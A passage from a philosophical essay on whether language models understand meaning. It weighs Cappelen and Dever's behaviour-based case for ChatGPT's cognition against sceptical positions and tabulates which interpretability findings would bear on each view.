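Internal evidence could test the pragmatic kind. Suppose a user thinks Mia's ice is in the freezer and asks whether it is ready to use. The model replies that Mia left it in the sun. If the model wrote this to correct the user, it should represent the user's mistaken belief, and changing that representation should make the correction disappear. If the reply stayed the same, the model might just be repeating a relevant fact. A positive result would be good evidence that the model has states that work like an intention to inform.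 It would not satisfy people who think intending requires consciousness, and it would not address the 2021 parrot paper's condition that somebody be accountable for the truth of what the model says.

### Arguing from what models do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with understanding, beliefs and desires. They start with simple observations, such as ChatGPT's understanding of a question about the capital of France, and infer the rest from general assumptions about how mental states go together.

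Cappelen and Dever accuse many sceptics of wrongly inferring that a model is *just* a text predictor because it predicts text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might claim that text prediction fully explains what the model does. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that anyone who leaves understanding off the list of things to explain has already assumed that the model lacks it. They also deny that poor performance shows the absence of a mind, since children have minds but often give irrelevant answers or make things up.

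In their chapter headings, they tell readers to ignore the octopus and the Chinese room, and they say that mechanistic interpretability cannot reveal a model's mental states. So, like Searle, they give internal evidence no role in deciding whether a model understands, although they reach the opposite conclusion.

The weakness of this approach is that it starts from the claim that ChatGPT understands the question, which is what the critics dispute. Cappelen and Dever can fairly point out that people also judge one another's understanding by observation. But Block's machine would appear to understand the question just as well. If observation alone is enough, they have to either credit the machine with understanding or explain why the way it produces answers matters when the way ChatGPT does so doesn't.

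### Which internal findings would matter

The table lists findings that should change someone's mind on each position.

| Position | Internal findings that would matter |
|---|---|
| Meaning is a link between form and communicative intent (Bender and Koller) | For text-only models, none that shows only relations among words; for others, states that track what speakers intend |
| No program is sufficient for understanding (Searle) | None about computation |
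| Meaning comes from relations among concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Whether concepts are related as they are in people, and whether the model uses those relations |
| Words refer through a community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | None that fixes the referent, but perhaps signs of an implicit intention to follow the community's usage |
| Content comes from causes and function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Whether a state carries information that the model uses, combined with evidence from its training |
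| Grounding belongs to organisms (Cojocariu) | None in a system that is not an organism |
| Observed behaviour supports full cognition (Cappelen and Dever) | None |

Evidence of broadcast matters most if meaning comes from relations among concepts. Claude's shared state for France, for example, has some of the relations that make up the concept. If meaning depends instead on causes and function, the swaps help to show that the model uses the information, but researchers also need to know how training shaped the state. They could compare saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see whether a state became more accurate because developers rewarded true answers.

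Negative results would be as irrelevant as positive ones on the views that give internal findings no role. If Anthropic had found no J-space in Claude, Searle's argument would be no stronger, and Cappelen and Dever would have no reason to change their minds.
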